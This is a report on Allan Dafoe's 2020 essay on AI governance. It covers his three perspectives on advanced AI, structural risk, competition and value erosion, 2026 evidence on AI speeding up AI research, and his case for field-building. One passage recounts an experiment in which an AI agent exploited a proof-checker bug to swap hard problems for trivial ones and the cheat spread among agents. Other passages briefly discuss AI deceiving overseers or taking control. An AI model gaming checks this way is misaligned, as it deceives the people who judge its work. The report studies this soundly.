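# Allan Dafoe's "AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact" (2020)

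## The essay, its author and the ideas it starts from

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) is a short essay on how people should prepare for advanced artificial intelligence and how research can help. Dafoe, a political scientist, makes two claims. The first is that nobody knows what form advanced AI will take, so those who want the transition to go well should prepare for several forms, including some much less dramatic than the sudden appearance of a superhuman machine. The second is that research on the subject does more good through the people it trains, and the expertise and standing they acquire, than through the written answers it produces.

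Dafoe posted the essay on 17 September 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. At the time he directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at Oxford. He wrote mainly for longtermists, people who give great moral weight to how the far future goes and so worry about dangers that could cut it short. Unlike some of them, he also wanted preparation for "more conventional scenarios", and he thought a reader who cared only about present-day policy could still see the value of the field. The post won a forum prize and, according to GovAI's annual report for 2020, drew more votes than any other that September. Dafoe still recommends it on his website as an overview of his views.

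Dafoe compares three "perspectives" on AI's arrival: one or a few superintelligent agents, a large and mixed population of AI systems, and a general purpose technology like electricity. He uses "scenarios" for possible courses of events. Readers may call the three perspectives "trajectories", but Dafoe uses "trajectory" only for the technical development of AI.

The essay exists in two versions. This report quotes the forum text, a copy of which was kept by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that then housed GovAI. The version on Dafoe's own site is worded slightly differently. Most of the changes are cosmetic, such as letters in place of numbers in a list, but two affect the second claim. The forum text describes a view on which research is valuable for "answering" important questions. The site has "producing written answers" instead, which makes the view narrower and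 easier to argue against. The forum text also says that most of the value of supporting research lies in growing the field, to which the site adds "today", leaving room for the balance to change.

### A student of war and technology

Dafoe described his roundabout route to AI in an interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had persuaded him that very powerful computers would probably arrive within a century, but he did not share Kurzweil's optimism about what would follow. He began a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell, hoping to work on AI and humanity, and wrote a master's thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change.

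One of his cases was nineteenth-century Japan. The Tokugawa rulers tried to keep the outside world away and preserve the society they preferred, until Commodore Perry arrived from the United States and ended their isolation. Dafoe concluded that military and economic competition limits a group's freedom to choose its own way of life. In 2025, in a second interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that technology only opens the door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". This view is some way from strict determinism, because the pressure comes from other people rather than from the technology itself.

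He then moved to political science. His doctoral dissertation at Berkeley (2012) was about reputation and honour as causes of war, and he later published on why democracies seldom fight one another and on statistical methods for telling causes from correlations. In 2015 he returned to his old subject with a paper setting out the varieties of technological determinism and when each holds.

By then he was at Yale, and AI was still something he talked about with friends. He told Wiblin and Harris that he used to reassure his friends there was plenty of time, because machines still could not beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 the company DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, a program that could. Dafoe had meant to wait for tenure before working on AI, but he dropped that plan and wrote to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute whose book *Superintelligence* had done much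 to draw attention to the dangers of advanced AI.

### GovAI up to 2020

Sources date GovAI's beginnings from 2015 to 2018, depending on which organisation they treat as its start. GovAI's own account lists a Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale (2016), a Governance of AI Program at Oxford (2017), and then the Centre, which it says Dafoe founded in 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) traces the Oxford programme, which Bostrom and Dafoe directed together, to a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center that opened in 2015 under Bostrom.

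GovAI's founding in 2018 was partly a change of name. GovAI wrote in its report for that year that it now called itself a centre to signal its growth and its plans to grow further. People used both names for a while. At the end of August 2018, the Future of Life Institute's article still used "Program", although Dafoe had just put "Centre" on the title page of his research agenda. So 2016 is a fair date for the start of the work and 2018 for the start of the institution.

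GovAI was a small group, with five full-time researchers reported in 2018. In 2019 it counted seven core researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators, and its first summer fellowship attracted more than 250 applications for what turned out to be five places. Its annual report for 2020, the year Dafoe published the essay, lists a core team of 9 researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators, with money from the large philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council. As director of a grant-funded group with far more applicants than places, Dafoe had an evident interest in the second claim, that training people is worth more than the papers they write. That does not make the claim wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from outside the group.

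Dafoe had mapped the field two years earlier in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). He sorted its questions into three clusters: what AI can do and how fast it will improve; how firms, governments and publics will contend over it; and what institutions they would build if they cooperated. He deliberately gave no strong advice about which questions to study first. The 2020 essay added an argument for spreading effort across different views of how AI will arrive, and an account of how work on any of these questions would do good.

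### What "AI governance" covers

For Dafoe, AI governance is about getting humanity through the arrival of advanced AI as well as possible. That includes how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. He deliberately uses "advanced" loosely, to mean systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than those of 2020, with or without human-like general intelligence.

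In the agenda, Dafoe had distinguished AI governance from AI safety. Researchers in AI safety study the technical questions of how to build AI, while researchers in AI governance study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Dafoe's later chapter, *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses* (2022), defines AI governance as the norms and institutions that shape AI, together with the policy and research efforts to make it go well.

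Readers of the forum post soon asked whether any of this defines a distinct subject. One commenter thought the 2020 definition amounted to another name for the whole problem of AI risk, and guessed that Dafoe meant all the non-technical work on it. To this commenter, it seemed easier to think about a secret government project to build superintelligence, like the Manhattan Project, separately from policies to protect equality in an economy full of ordinary AI.

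One reply conceded that definitions by exclusion are seldom satisfying, though it called the non-technical reading "basically my favourite definition". A better definition would have a descriptive part, about the institutions and incentives that shape what developers and users do, and a normative part, about how the transition ought to go. The replies defended the broad label on the grounds that the field was young. Nobody yet knew which of its problems were most pressing, so it made sense to group them for now and let people specialise as understanding improved. The same expertise, for example in the history of nuclear weapons, would also be useful for several problems.

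The sceptic did not accept the example, with reason. Knowing how states built and controlled the bomb helps much more with a secret superintelligence project than with inequality that arises from the dealings of thousands of companies. By the end of the exchange, the sceptic was willing to use "AI governance" as a label but still doubted that any positive definition would cover the same work.

The argument from youth holds up better against this than the argument from shared expertise. It applies Dafoe's first claim to the borders of the field. If it is unclear which dangers will matter most, it is too early to split up the people who study them. Dafoe makes a further argument in the essay itself, which the commenters did not take up, that the policy areas affect one another. Competition law for AI companies and the rivalry between great powers, for instance, affect each other, so a specialist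 in either who ignores the other will get things wrong. This supports the conclusion that specialists should talk to each other, which is somewhat weaker than the conclusion that they belong to one field.

The non-technical definition is also flawed, because a whole cluster of the 2018 agenda concerns technical matters, such as how to measure and forecast progress in AI and how difficult safety will be. Governance researchers need to know these things to advise anyone. The topics belong together because of the decisions the work is supposed to inform, and an economist, a historian and a computer scientist can all contribute to those decisions.

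### Existential risks and risk factors

Dafoe's readers are most concerned with decisions that affect existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as such destruction, even if everyone lived.

Dafoe takes the definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, and in a footnote he repeats Ord's estimates for the next hundred years. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at 1 in 10, and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. These are one careful person's judgements, and no method exists for checking them. A longtermist who took them at face value might conclude that nuclear war deserves about a hundredth as much attention as unaligned AI.

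Dafoe avoids that conclusion by using another of Ord's ideas, the existential risk factor, which is something that raises existential risk indirectly. A nuclear war that left most of humanity alive could still wreck the trust and the governments needed to handle AI safely, and its full contribution to existential risk would then exceed the direct figure. Dafoe compares this to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than money spent on chemotherapy. He relies on the concept to argue that an audience preoccupied with extinction should care about labour markets or the quality of public debate.

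The idea of a risk factor also needs to be used carefully, because almost anything bad can be described as a risk factor for something worse. The comparison with smoking makes the idea seem better supported than it is, since epidemiologists have measured how much smoking raises the risk of cancer and nobody has done the same for inequality and extinction.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Dafoe also separates risks by how the harm comes about. The distinction comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national security site Lawfare in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to dividing all AI risks into misuse and accident. Misuse occurs when a person uses AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with faked video made for political sabotage. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads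 the road. In both cases somebody could have prevented the harm shortly before it happened, through better motives, more caution or more skill.

In the third kind of risk, structural risk, a technology changes the incentives and institutions around people, and harm follows although no one person's malice or mistake is to blame. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, to which he attributes urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. Sprawl begins when families buy cars and can then afford bigger houses further out. Shops follow them, and it becomes hard to live there without a car. Each step is reasonable for whoever takes it, and the engine works as its designers intended. Climate change has the same form, except that the people harmed may live on another continent or in another century. One can still blame an oil company for its lobbying or a government for its delay,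 but the claim is that changing the behaviour of any one of them would leave most of the harm in place.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe in effect propose this test when they consider how much the danger would shrink if a single person or group behaved better. The misuse or accident description is adequate if the danger would largely disappear, but if it would stay about the same, the cause is structural. They use the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

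They see AI and structure as influencing each other. AI can alter structure, for example, if better analysis of sensor data lets one state locate another's missiles and submarines. A state that fears losing its power to retaliate has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its intentions are defensive, and the resulting war might involve no AI. Structure can also produce what look like simple AI failures. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors', and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

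The Uber case supports the argument but also exposes a weakness in the categories, because it was an accident that involved a choice many people would call negligent, made under commercial pressure. Later writers have disagreed about how to classify such cases. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended catastrophes somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that "accident" already implies blame, as when people hold Boeing responsible for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Another forum writer stopped sorting risks into the three categories and kept the simpler point that things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, often in combination.

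Dafoe mostly avoids this difficulty in the essay by calling misuse, accident and structure "lenses", since one can look at the same crash through all three. He complains that most analysts who start from superintelligence ("many" in the version on his site) use only the first two. If he is right, measures aimed at the last person in the chain, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, will miss a good part of the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded from this that the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy should be joined by social scientists and historians, many of whom have spent their careers studying how wars, segregation and climate change come about without anyone necessarily wanting them.

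## Three pictures of how advanced AI could arrive

Dafoe bases his first claim on three perspectives about what advanced AI will be. They differ on how many powerful systems there will be, how suddenly those systems will arrive, and how much they will resemble agents, which plan and act to achieve goals.

### The three perspectives

The superintelligence perspective starts from one AI agent, or a few, with cognitive abilities far beyond those of humans. Dafoe finds it best developed in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. He thinks it is most useful for scenarios of fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from modest to overwhelming abilities. This could happen through an intelligence explosion, where AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. Intelligence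 helps an agent gain wealth and military power, so an agent with vastly more intelligence than anyone else could take control from humans altogether.

AI safety research is the obvious response, and Dafoe adds two governance problems. The first is managing competition, because developers who think they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners. The second, which he calls constitution design, is creating the institutions a successful developer will need to settle who controls the superintelligence and who shares in its benefits. Progress on one problem can ease another. Less intense competition leaves more time for safety work, and technical ways to check what a rival is doing could make an agreement between states possible.

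The AI ecology perspective replaces the single agent with a large and varied population of AI systems. Some may behave like agents, while others are more like services or corporations. No single system has to be a genius, as long as the systems, alone or together with people, exceed what humans could otherwise do on strategically important tasks. Dafoe gives two very different examples, and the first shows that this picture is not necessarily reassuring. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of machine agents that multiply until they live at subsistence level. They displace biological humans from the economy without a superintelligence ever taking over. Eric Drexler, in his work on "comprehensive AI services", expects many narrow services, each superhuman at its own job, and thinks they would be easier to build safely than one general agent.

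In the general purpose technology perspective, AI resembles steam power, electricity or computers, which changed society without any single machine being especially powerful. Even mundane AI, combined with better sensors and robots, could reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance and repression cheaper, concentrate world markets in fewer companies and weaken nuclear deterrence. Dafoe considers this perspective closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts.

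Dafoe points out that the perspectives are not mutually exclusive. The first two conflict as descriptions of a single moment, since one agent cannot be far ahead of everybody while a varied population has the same abilities, but they can follow one another. Ordinary AI could change labour markets and the military balance for some years, companies could come to run on populations of agents, and one developer's systems could then become far more capable than the rest. Anyone who cared only about that last stage would still want to know what governments, companies and rivalries the earlier stages had left in place.

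### The argument for a broad portfolio

What people expect affects where they should put money and effort. Dafoe's argument on this runs roughly as follows:

1. The more one expects a machine agent to gain a decisive advantage, especially through rapid self-improvement that begins soon, the more attention belongs on the groups most likely to build it, and on their culture, organisation and safety expertise.

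2. The more one expects an AI ecology or a general purpose technology, the wider the effort must spread. The total danger may be just as great, but it lies in many different scenarios, and so do the opportunities to reduce it. Existing institutions matter more, and the work needs social scientists and policy specialists.

3. We are very uncertain which of these dynamics will matter most.

4. So people who worry about the long-term risks should hold a broad and diverse portfolio of research, policy work and field building.

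Dafoe illustrates his conclusion with the metaphor of a metropolis, a hub densely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated island.

The first premise combines how fast AI improves with how many agents there are, but the two can vary independently. If self-improvement took off inside three companies next year, those companies would deserve close attention even if the result was millions of agents. If a single dominant agent emerged slowly over thirty years, governments would have time to act. The premise depends mostly on speed and on the concentration of development in a few places.

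The weak step in Dafoe's argument is from uncertainty about which perspective matters to a broad portfolio of work. Someone who gives the superintelligence perspective a 90% chance of being the one that matters should hold a different portfolio from someone who gives it 30%, though both are uncertain. Even equal odds would not be enough to justify breadth, because someone who wants to do the most expected good should put everything into the best option unless returns fall as more people work on it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the first few specialists on a subject achieve more than the next few. Dafoe does not state this premise, but he calls the field new and relatively neglected, which makes it plausible.

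Timing is also a reason to begin with the leading developers. Expertise that takes ten years to build would come too late for a danger that arrives in two, and if AI spreads slowly, there will be time to broaden the effort later. But experts on subjects like nuclear deterrence can't be trained quickly, so a community that waits for proof that it needs one won't have one in time.

Dafoe concedes that breadth makes prioritising harder. Choosing between subjects is much harder when each gets some weight than when most get none. He does not want to "blindly fund and work on every problem", but he gives no method for ranking them beyond continued deliberation. He argues well against attending only to superintelligence, but his argument does not establish whether the other perspectives should get a tenth of the effort or two thirds.

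### Five pathways to catastrophe

A longtermist could accept all of this and still doubt that ordinary AI threatens humanity's long-term future. Dafoe describes five pathways by which it could. Some lead directly to existential catastrophe, and others are risk factors that make one more likely.

The first risk is nuclear instability. Better sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons could make nuclear forces more vulnerable to a first strike, and autonomous systems could escalate a crisis faster than people can stop it. The second is war caused by shifts in power. A rising state cannot credibly promise to show restraint once it is stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now, especially if technology favours the attacker. The third is inequality and lasting totalitarianism. AI could displace workers, concentrate wealth in a few winning companies and make surveillance cheap, and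 in the extreme case support a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could remove. The fourth is damage to public deliberation. If social media and manipulation leave democracies polarised and without agreed facts, they will be worse at steering advanced AI. The fifth, which Dafoe calls value erosion, is the loss of things people care about through competition.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) took up the three perspectives in an early paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They argued that existing kinds of AI could raise existential risk even if nobody ever built human-level AI, through effects on the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and on the security of information. One of their cases is Australia's proposal in February 2021 to make platforms pay for the news they carried. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site,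 and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country before the parties reached an agreement.

The case is good evidence that a technology company can put pressure on a government. Such pressure is still far from causing extinction, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the connection as a hypothesis, without estimating its strength. They also acknowledge that they mostly leave out the benefits of AI, so their account cannot show whether AI raises or lowers existential risk on balance.

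*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes more fully how a structural process could itself be the catastrophe. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and people lose the means to push back, since a strike does not threaten an employer who can run the factory without the strikers. Losses in one area then make the others worse. For example, companies with few workers can lobby governments that no longer depend on taxing wages. Humans could permanently lose their influence without any AI system plotting to take it. The paper is most convincing on why this drift would be hard to reverse in its late stages. It is less clear why voters would not use the real power they would still hold in the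 early stages.

### Value erosion and the cost of a contest

Dafoe reaches value erosion by generalising from the race to build AI. If safety slows a developer down, competition gives that developer a reason to skimp on it. The same should apply to anything else people value that reduces competitiveness, and Dafoe suggests privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as present-day examples. In the long run, the countries, companies or autonomous AIs that compete best could spread and make their values permanent, however bad those values are. Dafoe already held that competition forces societies to adopt the technologies their rivals use, and this argument extends that view to values.

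One commenter on the forum found this confusing, because competition often rewards safety. Parents pay more for safe baby products and drivers pay more for safe cars, so manufacturers advertise safety. The commenter thought that when competition does reduce safety, it is usually because customers don't think the extra protection is worth the price. When Ford offered seat belts and a padded dashboard as a $27 option, only 2% of buyers took it. The commenter agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but for a different reason, which is that an unsafe AI harms third parties who have no say in the sale. If advanced AI endangered only its developers and their customers, the commenter wrote, it "would not be a big problem".

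Dafoe replied that he had meant safety for the developer, and perhaps for the world, rather than for a customer choosing a product. He agreed that competition encourages safety where safety helps to win, and that harm to third parties can make a race much worse. But he argued that competitors will reduce their own safety even when they alone bear the risk. He proposed defining "safety" as what remains after setting aside everything that also improves performance. He measured competitive pressure by how much an extra unit of investment raises the chance of winning. The pressure is zero in a lottery, or when one side is hopelessly behind, and can be very high when the two sides are nearly even.

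A small worked example, which is this report's own, shows what he had in mind. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

where r stands for how strongly spending affects the result. At r = 0 the contest is a coin toss, at r = 1 each side's chance is proportional to its spending, and at r = 2 a lead in spending counts for more than that. Each developer chooses its spending to maximise 100 times its chance of winning, minus what it spends. Setting the derivative to zero for a contest in which both spend the same gives 100r/(4x) = 1, so x = 25r. Suppose each has a budget of 60, and whatever it does not spend on winning goes to safety.

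| r | Each side spends on winning | Each side has left for safety | Each side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 25 | 35 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 1/2 |

As the contest becomes more sensitive to spending, safety budgets fall from 60 to 10 and neither side's chances improve. At r = 2, the two sides together spend 100 on a prize of 100. Both would be better off agreeing to spend nothing, but then either could win outright by secretly spending a little.

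No third party suffers in this contest, which supports Dafoe's reply. But each developer still does its rival an uncompensated harm, as Dafoe says, because its spending lowers the rival's chance of winning. The commenter was right that the problem is an uncompensated harm but wrong to look for it only among third parties. The example also leaves out the possibility that neglecting safety destroys the prize, which would give both developers a selfish reason to be careful.

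Dafoe's argument depends heavily on his definition of safety. If "safety" means the part that does nothing for performance, we should expect competition to reduce it. How large that part is remains an open question. Competition should solve some of the problem, since an AI company that leaks its customers' data will lose business. But a company is much less likely to lose business over a small chance that a future model will deceive the people who oversee it.

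### The superintelligence perspective in 2026

Rapid self-improvement was mostly theoretical when Dafoe wrote. The most direct evidence on it now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

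The figure of two depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

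Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply revised its expectations. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

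The forecasts are not independent of METR's report, since Lifland and colleagues name it as the biggest single reason for the change. They also checked against other methods. Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

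An acceleration can also have a more ordinary cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two separate straight lines fitted those three measures best, as one would expect from a single important invention. A feedback loop should instead produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. METR's finding matters more for the superintelligence perspective because it concerns the loop itself.

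All of this strengthens the case for paying close attention to the leading developers. But it is evidence about speed, and is little help in predicting whether the result will be one agent or many.

### Populations of agents, and AI as an ordinary technology

The most useful source on the number of agents is Genewein, Franklin and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which Dafoe helped write after moving to Google DeepMind. They ask how AI might go from the level of a typical human to artificial superintelligence, which they define as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They describe four pathways: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, collectives of many agents, and AI that improves AI. The pathways can run in parallel, and progress on one may speed up the others.

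The collective pathway is a more technical form of the AI ecology perspective. Agents could combine into something like a fully automated corporation, or trade in markets. Genewein and colleagues cite Drexler for the idea that such groups could emerge from a market in AI services without anyone designing them. Even if individual systems stopped improving at about human level, growth in computing power might allow millions of copies to run within a few years. It is unclear whether a million copies of the same model would be much smarter together than one copy. Today's groups of agents often gain by working in parallel, with little division of labour.

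Genewein and colleagues also say that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, and they set a high bar in their definition partly to avoid separating individuals from collectives. This blurs the line between Dafoe's first two perspectives. If a company ran a million copies of one model under central direction, they could reasonably be called either an agent or an ecology. Who directs them and how quickly they improve would matter more for governance than which term is used.

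They recount an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues that shows why an ecology needs institutions. The researchers had a group of agents prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats or make anyone step in. The experimenters concluded that with such powers the objectors could have contained the cheating. Better rules for the group might therefore have been enough without any change to the agents, much as Dafoe would expect from a structural problem.

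The best-known recent defence of the general purpose technology perspective is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They mainly argue that putting a capability to use takes much longer than inventing it, because firms, professions and regulators have to change how they work, which they expect to take decades. Genewein and colleagues allow that societies could adapt in this way, without great disruption.

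But they also give a reason to expect large effects even if the best models stop improving. They estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by at least three-quarters each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost at most about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. The cognitive work that today's models can do would become a cheap commodity, as mechanical work did in the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this estimate and still doubt that change would come so fast, because hospitals and courts reorganise more slowly than prices fall.

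Dafoe listed a fall in labour's share of income as one effect under this perspective. In the United States, that share has been falling gradually for decades, since long before the current generation of models, so the decline should not be attributed to AI. Changes in market power, trade and profits can all affect the share. Better evidence of an effect from AI would be a larger fall in the industries and occupations that use AI most than in comparable ones that use it little.

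## Why the papers are said to be the smaller part of the value

A broad portfolio identifies which subjects deserve work but leaves open what researchers should try to achieve within each one. Dafoe answers this with his second claim, that most of the value of governance research lies outside what the researchers write.

### From research to decisions

Dafoe starts from what he calls the asset-decision model, in which researchers build assets that later improve important decisions. The decision-makers could be AI researchers, activists, chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state. The assets include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks and a more cooperative outlook. They also include competent, well-motivated advisers and the credibility, authority and connections those advisers need to be heard.

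Suppose an economist spends two years studying export controls on computer chips. She writes a paper, but she also comes to understand the chip industry, gets to know the officials who write the controls and can answer a question at a day's notice. If a minister has to decide on a new control five years later, the paper or the economist could help. Both could also fail to help if the decision comes before the work is ready, the economist has no way to reach the minister, or her advice is bad.

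One view, the product model, is that research is valuable mainly for its answers to specific questions. Dafoe thinks this suits applied research on a well-defined problem, such as COVID-19 vaccine research. Its funders wanted a usable vaccine and could tell whether they had one, and patients can benefit from a vaccine without any contact with its inventors. He thinks the model is popular partly because researchers have reasons to promote it. Grant applications need a concrete story about what the money will produce, and academic careers depend on publications.

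Dafoe prefers the field-building model, which adds five other assets:

- Research brings people with different kinds of expertise to AI governance.
- Researchers become more competent as a by-product of the work.
- People with thoughtful views on long-term risks gain intellectual authority and prestige.
- The field gains a wider network, access to more talent, better career paths and more room for junior people.
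- Research groups can select, train and vouch for junior researchers, and help them find jobs.

### What the 80% estimate can tell a funder

Dafoe attributes only about a fifth of the value of AI governance research to the written product, and the rest to the other assets. In a footnote he puts the product's share higher for AI safety, but still below 50%. He gives no calculation for either figure. A difference between the fields is plausible, because a company can copy a safety technique without hiring its inventor, while someone usually has to adapt a treaty analysis to the negotiation at hand.

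Dafoe's estimate that papers are the smaller part of the value would be correct whether dropping them lost a little of the value or most of it, so a funder can't use it to decide what to cut. Suppose the papers account for 20 of a research programme's total value of 100, and everything else for 80. If none of that 80 depends on the papers, a funder that stops paying for them loses only 20. If 60 of it does, the funder loses 80. The 60 could come from researchers learning by having to defend an argument in print, officials trusting them because of a good report, and directors hiring junior people on the strength of what they have written. The remaining 20 would come from courses and introductions that need no papers.

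Although Dafoe considers the papers the smaller part of the value, he writes that it may still be best for most people to concentrate on producing good research. He compares this to how governments fund basic science. They award grants mainly on the merits of the research, but justify the spending by what the country gains along the way, such as expertise, training and spin-off companies.

The claim changes little about most researchers' daily work. It matters more to funders, who should ask what became of the people in a programme as well as what they published. It also gives a reason to support a young researcher's mediocre first paper, which the product model does not.

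### Plans and planning

Dafoe's main argument for the field-building model concerns the international control of AI, which he considers one of the field's most important problems. Competition over AI, especially military competition, might one day become so dangerous that states want to restrain it. The terms they could agree on would depend on the strength of governments, the nature of the danger and how people perceive it, the points at which anyone can control AI development, where the technology is heading, and relations between the great powers. Nobody can know all this years in advance, so Dafoe predicts that any blueprint written that early is "almost guaranteed to fail".

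Dafoe still wants people to try writing blueprints, because the attempt shows them where the difficulties lie. He quotes Eisenhower's maxim that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and gives his own study of international control as an example. He learned a great deal about it through research, reading and conversation. He finds the lessons hard to write down, but believes he can apply the most important ones to whatever situation arises.

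This is a good argument against expecting a finished treaty from a think tank. It is less convincing against written work in general, because a plan that fails as a whole can still contain usable parts, such as a method for inspecting data centres, which a diplomat could use without knowing who devised it. Other researchers can also find mistakes in a paper, but they can't easily check knowledge that an adviser is unable to write down. An adviser who has drawn the wrong lessons from twenty years of reading may therefore never find out.

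### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

The essay's historical case begins in 1913, when H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched their political consequences. This helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see early that the world would need global control to avoid a catastrophic arms race. But American officials could not work out from such general foresight what to offer the Soviet Union in 1946. The right offer depended on disputes over Eastern Europe, espionage, how states make and control atomic weapons, the rules of the new United Nations and the personalities of a few people.

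*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives a more detailed account. The physicist Niels Bohr took his fears of an arms race to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, about a year before the United States used the bomb. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The committee asked consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer for a proposal, and by March it had a detailed plan. The plan depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan's approach to enforcement as transparency and cooperative security rather than immediate punishment.

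Bernard Baruch made important changes to the American proposal before presenting it to the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan, and the negotiations had failed by the end of the year. Haggling still continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, according to the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, with much weaker powers.

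Dafoe emphasises how much individuals mattered. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, almost scuttled the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. His control of the information about nuclear weapons and the world's nuclear supplies had also let him encourage American officials to believe that their monopoly would last a long time. In Dafoe's view, Baruch then distorted the plan and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts on many subjects who can adapt their knowledge to the problem at hand and who have the trust of people in power.

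The case supports part of this argument well. Oppenheimer's group could produce a detailed plan in a couple of months because its members already understood the technology. But the case is poor evidence that expertise leads to good outcomes, because the experts' plan failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because the two powers had conflicting interests around the world and very different expectations, and increasingly mistrusted each other. If they are right, a better advocate than Baruch would probably have failed as well.

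They also warn that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to focus more on how people formed beliefs and made choices along the way than on how it ended. On that reading, the experts clearly influenced what the United States proposed, but nobody can say whether different experts would have prevented the arms race.

Wells is a better example for the product model. He had no part in the negotiations of 1946, but he had published his ideas decades earlier, and a physicist used them.

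Nuclear weapons and AI also differ greatly. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI, that knowledge of AI is more widely spread, and that states can check on one another's nuclear weapons more easily than on their AI. In 1946 people had also just seen what the bomb did to two cities. Dafoe wants an even wider range of expertise for AI because there is more uncertainty about it.

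### When written answers matter more

Dafoe limits his claim in another footnote, where he says the product model fits better as particular problems become clearer and more urgent and need a written solution. His extreme example is drafting a constitution for an important new institution, though he adds that the drafters' unwritten knowledge would still be critical.

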